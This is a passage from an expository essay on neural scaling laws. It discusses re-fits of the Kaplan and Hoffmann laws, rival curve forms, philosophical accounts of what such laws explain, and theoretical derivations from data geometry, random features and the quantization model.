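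Several groups have since tested these explanations. According to Li and colleagues, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results by changing the learning-rate schedule, which parameters they counted, and other training settings, but used only 16 training runs. Pearce and Song (2024) also attribute much of the gap to whether embeddings are counted. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered most of the discrepancy without changing the schedule, using two-layer networks that read only 100 tokens at a time. When they included embeddings in the parameter count, size and data grew at nearly the same rate. Without them, the exponents were 0.74 for size, very close to Kaplan's 0.73, and 0.39 for data, well above Kaplan's 0.27. The choice of which parameters to count therefore explains a large part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

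Hoffmann's numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extracted 245 runs from a figure in the original paper, repeated the fit, and could not recover the published law. Li and colleagues partly explained why. When they started the search from the published numbers, it stayed close to them, but a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit. The published solution seems to have been only a local optimum. Barkeshli and colleagues re-fitted the same runs after dropping the five with the highest losses.

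| Quantity in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | Published by Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit by Barkeshli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Coefficient A | 406 | 478 |
| Coefficient B | 411 | 2,144 |
| Exponent for growth of the best size with compute, β/(α + β) | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The coefficient B is five times larger in the re-fit, but the two formulas nearly agree within the range of the data. For a network of 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the published formula gives a loss of 2.19 and the re-fit gives 2.17. The published formula has a lower floor but falls more slowly, and these differences offset each other, as in the invented example. Far outside the data, they no longer do. With a thousand times as many parameters and tokens, the published formula gives 1.75 and the re-fit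 gives 1.85, which is a large difference so near the floor.

The re-fit also implies that the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), where C is compute, when model size and data grow in balance, so halving it would take about 50 times the compute. In the fit of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the whole loss would take a million times the compute.

### Rival curves

None of these corrections establishes that a power law is the right curve. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with an exponential decline to a constant, a + b·e^(−cx), which has the same number of adjustable constants. They report that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for curves in data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for curves in size. The average errors they list for individual datasets show a wider range for curves in data, from about 6 times smaller, for a four-layer network on natural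 text, to nearly 400 times smaller. The power law fits better in every case, but this is a weak test because an exponential flattens out within a narrow range of x, while these curves keep falling over several powers of ten.

They also trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next node in a random walk on a graph. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and the walk moves from each node to a neighbour chosen at random. Their main graph had about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links placed at random, and neither the graph nor the walks contained any power law. The loss still followed a power law plus a constant, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for amount of data. By mean squared error, the fits were nearly as good as those for natural language, and in some cases better.

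Learning a table of random links produces the same kind of curve, which supports the regularity by extending it to data that hardly resemble text. But it also means that the curve alone reveals little about language, and it poses a difficulty for theories that derive the power law from power laws in the data. The exponents do differ between the two kinds of data. In the same set-up, natural text gave exponents of 0.50 for model size and 0.41 for the amount of data.

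The two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts loss less accurately than its fame suggests. Barkeshli and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of Hoffmann's runs and tested it on the rest. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from size and data had almost half the mean squared error on the unseen runs. Fitting a separate curve of loss against data for each model size reduced the typical error from about 0.022 nats to 0.009. Some improvement was certain, because separate curves have many more adjustable numbers. However, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes, while the two-variable formula has a single exponent for all of them.

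The rival form proposed by Caballero and colleagues allows the exponent to change along the curve. With n breaks it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where i runs from 1 to n. Far below the first break, the reducible part falls with exponent c₀. Around x = d₁ the exponent changes to c₀ + c₁, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law plus a constant. Each break adds three adjustable numbers, and with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, as the researchers acknowledge. The real test is therefore how well it predicts larger scales.

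On that test, the broken power law gave better predictions than any of four other formulas for 69 per cent of the image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks in a published benchmark. Most of these tasks measure error rates on something other than the training objective, such as classifying images after seeing a few examples. For the test loss of language models, the table above shows a much smaller advantage over a single power law with a constant, and no advantage for the smallest model. The broken form matters more where the loss can rise before it falls again, as it sometimes does in translation networks, because an ordinary power law cannot change direction.

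Breaks also limit how far anyone can trust an extrapolation. When Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, performance changed abruptly at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if their points included runs with at least 720 examples. A researcher with only runs from before the break would have fit them well and seen no sign of the coming change.

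### A loss predicted in advance

The hardest test is a prediction for a run much larger than any in the fit. OpenAI reported one in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law to the final losses of smaller models, trained in the same way with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's actual loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance.

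This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing points, since nobody could adjust the formula to suit a run that had not finished. But it is a single success that a company chose to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because the report omits the model's size, training compute and data, and they do not know how many other predictions failed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* gives a reason for caution, since it found that Hoffmann's formula extrapolated poorly. However, OpenAI was predicting along a scaling path it had prepared, with one training method throughout, whereas the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has to cover every combination of size and data.

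### Which parts are stable

The general form has the best support. Across text, images, speech and random walks, test loss falls smoothly with scale at a decreasing rate, and a power law plus a constant describes it well over the ranges that researchers have measured. It is less certain that the curve is exactly a power law. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, warn that the functional form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that small networks often fall short because training fails to find good weights, even though such weights exist. If researchers found the best possible training method for each size separately, the power law in size might disappear, which would make it a regularity of networks as people currently train them.

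Exponents are stable only under fixed conditions. Within one study, with the same formula and way of counting, they can agree to within a few per cent, as the size exponent of Kaplan and colleagues did. They shift when someone adds the constant, counts the embeddings or changes the training recipe, and they differ between kinds of data. They also depend on which runs the researcher includes. Barkeshli and colleagues found this sensitivity in nearly all their fits, and their published error bars do not account for it. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in the recommended ratio of data to size. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 at large scale, and with only runs of at least 22, it recommended more than 22. The finding that size and data should grow in equal proportion has nevertheless held up fairly well, provided that the embeddings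 are counted. The re-fit of Hoffmann's formula gives growth exponents of 0.51 for size and 0.49 for data, and the neural network that replaced the formula gives 0.48 and 0.50.

The coefficients are hardly stable. They shift to compensate for changes in the exponent and the irreducible loss, so their values mean little outside the fit that produced them. The irreducible loss is more stable but still uncertain. Its values in the two versions of Hoffmann's formula differ by 0.13 nats, which is more than either version predicts a typical large model near the irreducible loss could gain from another tenfold increase in both size and data.

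The predicted loss is therefore more reliable than the fitted parameters used to calculate it, at least within the measured range and somewhat beyond it. An exponent reported alone is close to meaningless. Kaplan's 0.076 describes how the total loss falls with a parameter count that excludes embeddings, while Hoffmann's 0.34 describes how the loss above a fitted floor falls with a count that includes them, so the two values don't contradict each other.

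## Deciding what a scaling law explains and what it leaves to be explained

A scaling fit that accurately predicts new training runs might still explain nothing. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Some hold that the law routinely explains events, as when we say that a balloon swelled because it got warm. Others object that the law only describes the gas's behavior, because it leaves out the molecules. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, attribute much of this dispute to using "phenomenological" in several senses and not settling what one wants explained. Disputes about neural scaling laws have the same two problems.

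### Senses of "phenomenological"

Siegel and Craver are mechanists, meaning they hold that sciences such as biology explain how a thing behaves by showing how its parts work together. James Woodward and Michael Rescorla had objected that, on this view, citing the gas law could not explain a balloon's expansion. Siegel and Craver reply that a law can be phenomenological for several reasons, and that only some of them prevent it from explaining anything.

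A law might be phenomenological because it mentions only things that people can observe. Siegel and Craver attribute this sense to Cartwright, which seems to be a mistake, since she follows physicists in allowing phenomenological laws about particles that nobody can see. Scaling fits come close to meeting the description. We can count a network's parameters and training tokens and measure its test loss. The exception is the irreducible loss, because nobody can observe the entropy of human language, if that is what it measures. But whether a law is phenomenological in this sense has no bearing on whether it explains. An empty petrol tank explains why a car stopped, even though both facts are observable.

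The philosopher Wesley Salmon used the word "phenomenological" for regularities that are mere correlations. Storms tend to follow a fall in the barometer, but smashing every barometer would not prevent a storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the weather. A law that connects barometers with storms therefore cannot explain a storm. In machine learning, a developer's electricity bill is like the barometer. Larger training runs use more power, so test loss falls as the bill rises, and the relationship might even fit a power law. But if the price of electricity doubled, the bill would double and the loss would not change. Model size and training data are different, because changing them while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same changes the loss.

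John Stuart Mill called a law phenomenological when it was derivative, meaning that it holds only because of deeper facts that it does not mention. The gas law is derivative because it depends on the behaviour of molecules. Scaling laws are surely derivative in this sense too, even if nobody has derived them yet. Nobody supposes that a basic law of nature connects tokens of text with prediction error, so the connection must depend on facts about text, networks and the training algorithm.

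A phenomenal model is a separate idea with a confusingly similar name. Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan define it as a model that describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what alters the relation between them, without describing the relevant causes inside. A scaling fit matches this definition well, since it relates size and data to test loss. The number of parameters is a fact about the inside of the network, but a count of the parts does not show how they work together. The gas law also contains the amount of gas, which is in effect a count of molecules, and Siegel and Craver still treat it as a phenomenal model.

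Of these senses, only Salmon's rules out explanation altogether. A derivative law can still refer to real causes, and a phenomenal model can still help explain some things.

### The balloon and the better model

Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law is

pV = nRT

where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If the pressure stays roughly the same, the volume grows in proportion to the temperature. Heating the gas from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius, which is from 293 to 353 kelvin, makes it about 20 per cent larger. Suppose the rubber gives way at 15 per cent. The heating then explains why the balloon popped, and the law supplies the amounts. It also gives the outcome in cases that did not happen: at 50 degrees the gas would have expanded by only 10 per cent,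 and the balloon would have survived.

This last feature matters most to Woodward, whose theory of causal explanation Siegel and Craver adopt. On his view, a generalisation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed the cause. Salmon disagreed because he thought causes act through an unbroken chain of physical contact. In a gas, that chain consists of molecular collisions, which the law leaves out. His standard seems too strict, because it would also rule out explaining a fire by a dropped match unless one could follow the chemistry.

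If someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law is no help, because it only states the same fact more precisely. Siegel and Craver compare this to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep. They call an explanation etiological if it cites the causes that led up to something, and constitutive if it shows how the parts of a thing produce its behaviour. The gas law can contribute to an etiological explanation of the pop, but a constitutive explanation of the law has to cite the molecules. The philosopher Stuart Glennan suggested to them a simpler distinction, that one person wants to explain an event and the other a regularity.

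Suppose two language models, A and B, have the same size and design, but B trained on ten times as much text and has a lower test loss. A scaling law fitted to this family of models has an irreducible loss of 1.80 and a data exponent of 0.2, and A's loss is 2.30, so A's reducible loss is 0.50. Ten times the data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, which lowers it to about 0.32. B's loss should therefore be about 2.12. With only three times the data, the predicted loss would be about 2.20. If B's measured loss is close to 2.12, then "B had ten times the data" explains why B is better in the same way that the hair dryer explains the pop.

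The fit doesn't explain why the reducible loss follows a power law, or why the exponent is 0.2 rather than 0.4. Saying that the exponent is 0.2 because the loss falls by 37 per cent for each tenfold increase in data only restates the same fact. The exponent doesn't cause anything, either. Researchers can choose how much data to use but can't set the exponent directly, and it only summarises how the loss responded to the data.

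### Covering laws and the quail

Explaining the loss of model B is even easier on the older covering-law account, which Carl Hempel developed in the 1940s. On this account, we explain a fact by deducing it from well-confirmed laws and the particular circumstances. Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracked on a cold night. We can deduce the crack from the drop in temperature and laws about freezing water. He later also accepted explanations from statistical laws that make the fact highly probable. The loss of model B follows in the same way from the scaling fit and the amount of data, apart from some noise, so it seems to be a clear case of explanation by Hempel's standard.

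But the deduction also works in reverse. *From Causation to Explanation and Back* (Cartwright 2002) describes the standard example, a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce either length from the other, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Similarly, if model B's reducible loss is 0.63 times model A's, we can deduce that B had ten times the data, but B's loss does not explain why it had so much data. Even if the developer wanted a loss of 2.12 and worked out how much text to buy, the explanation is the developer's plan.

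The account also requires the laws to be true, and Cartwright objected in 1983 that this excludes most good explanations, since few true laws are available. *How The Laws Of Physics Don't Even Fib* (1986), a reply to her, points out that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had recognised this weakness in their original 1948 essay. This requirement is a serious problem for scaling fits. Any fit with particular numbers is false as a claim about all networks and all text, and a version restricted to one family of models and one range of scales covers little beyond the runs that produced it.

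Cartwright raised a further objection in her essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*. Suppose you ask why the quail in the garden bobs its head as it walks, and someone replies, "Because they all do." The reply may be true, and you can deduce from it that this quail bobs its head, but it explains nothing. Likewise, she argued, saying that all carbon atoms have five energy levels doesn't explain why the carbon in a particular experiment has five.

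The scaling explanation, that model B is better than model A because models with ten times the data are always better, can look just as empty.

One reason to think it escapes the objection is that researchers set the amount of data themselves. The quail generalisation mentions nothing that anyone could change to stop the head bobbing. In a scaling experiment, researchers vary the amount of data, hold the design fixed and measure the loss. Cartwright accepts, as a rule of thumb, that a controlled experiment like this is the best test of a causal claim. Her explanation of the dead camellias has the same form, and it needed no exact law. By that standard, the extra data explains the lower loss even if the scaling fit is only roughly true.

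However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of data as neatly as it appears to. Cartwright points out that in many systems, from the human circulation to a car's carburettor, nobody can change one cause without changing others. When a network processes its training text only once, ten times the text also means ten times the training steps and compute. Researchers can partly separate these by running the network over the same text repeatedly, which adds steps but no new text. They cannot do the same for a fit to compute, because compute rises only if the network is larger or processes more text. An explanation that cites ten times the compute is therefore shorthand for one that cites a larger network, more text or both.

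The defence also weakens when the models come from different developers, because then nobody has held the rest of the training recipe fixed. Cartwright describes graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower chance of admission than men overall, but the difference disappeared within departments because women were applying to the ones that were harder to get into. Something similar could happen with language models. If one developer filters its text carefully and another trains on ten times as much raw text, more data could appear to raise the loss in a chart of all their models, even though it lowers the loss for each developer separately.

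A well-controlled experiment can show that the extra data lowered the loss, but not why the reducible loss fell to 0.63 of its former value instead of 0.8. For that, one can only say that other models in the family behaved this way, which is like explaining why a quail bobs its head by saying that all quails do, the kind of answer Cartwright objects to. On balance, the scaling explanation escapes her objection when the question is what made B better than A, provided that the researchers controlled the comparison. It only partly escapes when the question is why B is better by that much, because the size of the gap depends on the exponent, which is itself a regularity in need of explanation.

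### What would explain the law itself

Siegel and Craver's distinction suggests what a better answer would look like, although they were not writing about neural networks. Their example is the kidney, which keeps the concentration of the blood steady. We can explain this ability constitutively, by describing how the kidney's filters and tubules work together, or etiologically, by describing how the kidney develops and why natural selection favoured it. So a regularity can have both kinds of explanation.

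A researcher could explain both how a trained network's weights work together to predict the next token and how the training algorithm and the text produced those weights. But a scaling law compares many networks, and even a complete account of one would not show why loss falls along a power law across the series. The explanation has to cover what changes from one network to the next, and that will probably involve the text and the training as much as the finished networks.

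It isn't obvious where an explanation of a scaling law should stop. Siegel and Craver leave the same question open for neuroscience, where textbooks describe the brain at several levels and nobody has a general rule for choosing among them. Some people would be satisfied if the exponent followed from the statistics of the text, while others would want to know which features larger networks learn that smaller ones miss. A theory might well satisfy the first group but not the second.

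Causal theories of explanation give little guidance on how to explain a scaling law. Hempel wanted to account for how Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as well as for why a radiator cracks in the frost. Cartwright observes that philosophers who replaced covering laws with causes left out the Kepler case, since one law does not cause another the way frost cracks a radiator. Deriving a scaling law from assumptions about data would likewise explain one regularity by others, and philosophers have no settled account of what makes such an explanation good.

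A scaling fit is useful to theorists apart from anything it explains. Siegel and Craver cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who thought that the best way to study a cognitive ability was to begin with a precise description of what it does, because this fixes what a theory has to explain. The claim that loss falls with scale is compatible with almost any theory of learning, but the claim that the reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.2, would eliminate many of them if the fit is sound.

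### Falling loss and what networks can do

People care about scaling laws mainly because larger models can do more, but the laws do not necessarily explain why they can. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that often go together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is testable but would be of little interest if loss had no connection with ability.

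Some researchers go further and argue that power laws are real but shallow. Their case rests on the random-feature model. In an ordinary network, training changes the weights in every layer, and the early layers come to pick out useful features of the input. In a random-feature model, the early weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the last layer, so the model never learns features. Maloney, Roberts and Sully derived the test loss of such a model in 2022 and found that it still falls as a power law if the covariance of the data, which records how each pair of quantities varies together, has a suitable power-law form.

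The argument continues with a thought experiment in which artificial data have the same covariance as natural data and no other structure. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many quantities), their averages and covariances determine the whole distribution, and the best way to predict one quantity from the others is a weighted sum. A large network could train on such data and produce an excellent scaling curve while learning only to compute weighted sums. So the curve cannot explain why a language model can translate or write programs.

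This is logically right, because if two systems have the same kind of curve but very different abilities, the curve does not explain the abilities. The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues are better evidence than the thought experiment, because they produced the familiar curve in ordinary transformers with every layer trained.

The same experiment counts against a stronger claim, often made alongside the argument, that scaling laws reflect only the covariance of the data, because the walks contained no power law that could carry over to the loss. The random-feature model shows that a suitable covariance is enough to produce the curve in a simple model that predicts numbers and measures squared error, but not that covariance produces it in language models, which predict tokens and minimise cross-entropy. Cartwright raises a similar doubt about Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which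 people want most of their neighbours to be like them but do not want complete segregation, and complete segregation results. The model may show that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it, but it does not describe how any real city became segregated.

The argument also considers only the shape of the curve. The exponents for natural text and for the random walks were quite different, and a low loss on one kind of data doesn't show what the loss will be on another. A language model's loss is measured on text that people wrote, some of which contains arithmetic, proofs and computer programs. A network needs some way to multiply if it is to give a high probability to "391" after "17 × 23 =" and to the correct answers for thousands of other products. Researchers who expect ability to follow from lower loss generalize this point. They think a network that predicts unseen text well must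 have compressed the patterns in its training text, and that the best compression is a model of whatever produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and note that it includes a leap from "the simplest model that fits the data" to "a simulation of the world".

Neither side can settle the matter by looking at the loss. Suppose, for example, that one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and that a network learns to multiply, so that the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 1 in 100 to 9 in 10. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1 nats, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.0000045 nats. Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss vary by far more than that from run to run, by a few hundredths of a nat. Learning to multiply therefore lowers the loss, but the fitted curve would look the same without it.

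Extra data could therefore explain both the lower loss and the new ability, much as low air pressure explains both a falling barometer and a storm. The comparison is imperfect because performance on multiplication contributes a tiny part of the loss, while a barometer reading is not part of a storm. Still, if researchers train two otherwise identical models and only the one with more text can multiply, the extra text is a good explanation of the difference. The argument from random features is compatible with this explanation and only rules out citing the power law as the reason.

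The strong hypothesis needs more than this, because it concerns abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably. Some of that suddenness may come from the way researchers score the answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Scoring only whole answers can make steady improvement look sudden. If a network gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 17 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent, 59 per cent.

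Rushing and Gomez-Lavin mainly object that the strong hypothesis is untestable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. They want its proponents to name particular abilities before training the larger model. They also doubt that current tests measure the abilities they are meant to. If they don't, even a correct prediction would be hard to interpret. A fit for test loss cannot predict particular abilities, because nothing in the formula represents an ability.

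## Deriving the law from a model of the data or the network

Physicists explain Boyle's law by deriving it from the motion of molecules. Explaining a scaling law in the same way requires deciding what corresponds to the molecules and what laws they obey.

### What is fundamental for a neural network

The obvious candidate is the training rule. In its simplest form it is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

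where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, η is the learning rate, and ∇L(θ(t)) is the gradient, which records how steeply the training loss rises as each weight increases. Developers choose this rule and the computer carries it out, apart from rounding errors.

Cartwright's doubts about fundamental laws in physics do not apply to the rule that updates a network's weights in training, because the rule covers every influence on a weight and nobody needs an idealised model to use it. Like a double pendulum, a network follows an exact rule and still behaves in a very complicated way. Simon and colleagues attribute the lack of a theory to this complexity, and add that nobody has found a simple description of the data.

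The rule is true, but it does not explain the scaling law. The only way to get an exponent from it is to train many networks and measure their losses, which is the experiment the scaling law summarises. The rule also does not specify the data, which can affect the exponent. In the experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues, the same set-up gave very different exponents for natural text and random walks. A derivation therefore needs a short description of the data and of what training achieves.

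Cartwright's account of physics does apply to these derivations. Theorists replace the text and the network with something simpler, derive a curve for the replacement, and then check whether real networks follow it. Simon and colleagues accept such simplifying assumptions as interim tools, provided that someone eventually explains them from first principles, so by their standard every derivation so far is provisional.

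### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a trained network maps its inputs to a surface, or manifold, with few directions of variation, keeping only those that matter for its task. The number of directions is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, d. Photographs of one face under a moving lamp, for example, vary in only a few ways even if each has a million pixels.

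Suppose a network has to reproduce a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. It divides the cube into s^(−d) small cubes of side s and uses a simple approximation in each. If each small cube takes a fixed number of parameters, the total number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d), so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).

The error depends on the approximation. A constant value in each cube is wrong by an amount proportional to s, which makes the squared error proportional to s². Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, and these networks can fit a sloping plane in each cube. A smooth function departs from its best plane by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and

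L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because it also grows as the square of the error close to the true probabilities. It falls towards the entropy of the data instead of zero.

With d = 8, the size exponent α is 0.5. Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth. With d = 50, it takes about 10^15 times as many. This may explain why scaling laws hold over so many powers of ten, since an enormous increase in size gives only a modest increase in resolution.

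Sharma and Kaplan derive the power law from geometry, assuming smoothness and a fixed dimension d. If d could only be calculated from the exponent, the theory would be, as they say, "tautological". They therefore measure d separately, from the distances between data points inside the trained network. For each point they divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.035 for d = 20.

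They first tested the theory on data they could control. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. The theory also predicts that when the function is a sum of functions of separate inputs, the exponent depends on the part with the most inputs rather than on the total dimension, because a network can learn each part on its own. Experiments with such sums agreed, as did experiments with other measures of error, which should change the factor of 4. These results are strong evidence that the mechanism operates in small networks imitating smooth functions.

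The evidence from real data is weaker. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, matched the prediction quite well, but the trends on three other image sets were less clear. For language, the exponent of 0.076 found by Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. These results are still consistent with the theory, which gives only a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, because a function with special structure may be easier to learn than a generic one. The first attention layer had a dimension of between 50 and 80, which would have matched the implied value well, but Sharma and Kaplan didn't count it because they had no good reason to prefer that layer.

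Later fits make the language result look weaker. The exponent of 0.076 comes from a formula with no irreducible-loss term. Besiroglu and colleagues re-fit Hoffmann's runs and found a size exponent of 0.35, which implies a dimension of only 11. A measured dimension above 90 satisfies the bound with either exponent, so satisfying it is little evidence for the theory.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

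Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend this argument to training data and separate it from a simpler effect. The simpler effect appears when the network's size is fixed and the amount of data grows. For any setting of the weights, the training loss is an average over a random sample of D examples, and its variance around the true average falls as 1/D. If the trained network depends smoothly on the training loss, chance errors in opposite directions cancel and leave a correction proportional to the variance. The gap between the loss and its final value therefore shrinks as D^(−1).

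The same reasoning applies to a network that grows wider while the data stay fixed, and gives a correction proportional to one over the width. In a deep network the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the exponent is 1 for width and one half for parameters. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling, and found it regardless of network design or dataset. This derivation assumes less about the data than any of the others. But it describes how the loss approaches a floor set by whichever resource is fixed, and developers mostly want to lower that floor.

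The floor falls by resolution-limited scaling, in which the scarce resource grows. If D examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to its nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that makes a good linear approximation near each example should then have a loss proportional to D^(−4/d) or lower. The data exponent followed this rule in the teacher and student experiments, but the relationship was less clear for two kinds of image network on standard datasets. Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the categories in an image task left the exponents unchanged, whereas changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect, as one would expect if the exponent depends on the geometry of the inputs.

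*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, a 2024 study of linear models, argues that the resolution-limited and variance-limited regimes are not separate. In its analysis, the bottleneck resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the other resources have the variance-limited exponent, so both are always present. This changes the vocabulary more than the predictions, but it means that a measured exponent of 1 may only show that researchers were increasing a resource that was not the bottleneck.

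### Random features on data with a power-law spectrum

Bahri and colleagues also analyze a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. Its loss depends on the spectrum of the data, which is the list of eigenvalues of the features' covariance from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a separate direction and measures how much the data vary along it. Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first because, as Lavie and colleagues explain, fitting them takes smaller weights.

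Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−(1+α)). Roughly, a model that has captured the first n directions has an error equal to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to n^(−α). The number of directions it can capture grows with the number of parameters N or the number of examples D, whichever is smaller, so the loss falls as N^(−α) or D^(−α).

Maloney, Roberts and Sully, in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solve a fuller version of this problem for a random-feature model, in the limit where both the training set and the network are very large. They show that increasing the number of nonlinear random features extends the power law in the spectrum, up to a limit set by the smaller of the number of features and the number of examples. A developer should therefore increase the two in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The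 loss levels off once the power law in the data ends.

Maloney and colleagues explain how a power law in the spectrum of the features becomes one in the test loss, but they do not explain the power law in the spectrum. They observed that the spectrum was approximately a power law, then built a model of the data with that property so that its test loss would show the familiar curve. A summary by IAIFI, an institute that connects physics and AI, is therefore generous in crediting them with reproducing scaling laws "from first principles".

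Bahri and colleagues explain the power law in the spectrum for one class of cases, smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface. A theorem of Hermann Weyl limits how slowly the spectrum of such a function can decay, and typical cases reach that limit. The power law therefore follows from the surface, with an exponent proportional to 1/d.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of geometry. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact, and that a network either has each one or lacks it. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. They also suppose that a network learns the most frequently used quanta first and that the frequencies of use follow a power law.

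Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each prediction needs exactly one skill. The loss on a prediction is u if the network lacks the skill and v, a smaller number, if it has it. A network with the first n skills has an average loss of

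L_n = v·(p_1 + … + p_n) + u·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals v plus (u − v) times the probability of needing a skill that the network lacks. An integral gives a good approximation to that probability:

∫ from n to ∞ of k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

The loss is therefore

L_n ≈ v + [(u − v) / (α·ζ(α+1))]·n^(−α)

which is an irreducible loss plus a power law in the number of skills. If α = 1, for example, the most common skill accounts for 61 per cent of predictions and the next for 15 per cent. A network with ten skills lacks the right one 5.8 per cent of the time, and a network with a hundred lacks it 0.6 per cent of the time.

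To get a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues relate the number of skills a network learns, n, to its size N and the number of training examples D. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the size exponent is α. If a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, the rarest skill it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, the data exponent β is 0.5, and a hundred times the data yields ten times the skills and a tenth of the reducible loss.

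The formula β = α/(1+α) has no free parameters, so one can check it against any study that reports both exponents. Bahri's and Maloney's models instead imply β = α.

| Scaling fit | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | β if β = α/(1+α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Hoffmann's runs, re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
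| Natural text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Random walks, Barkeshli and colleagues | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The quantization formula predicts better than β = α in three rows and worse in two, and re-fitting the same training runs changes it from the better prediction to the worse one. Michaud and colleagues made a similar comparison across older studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

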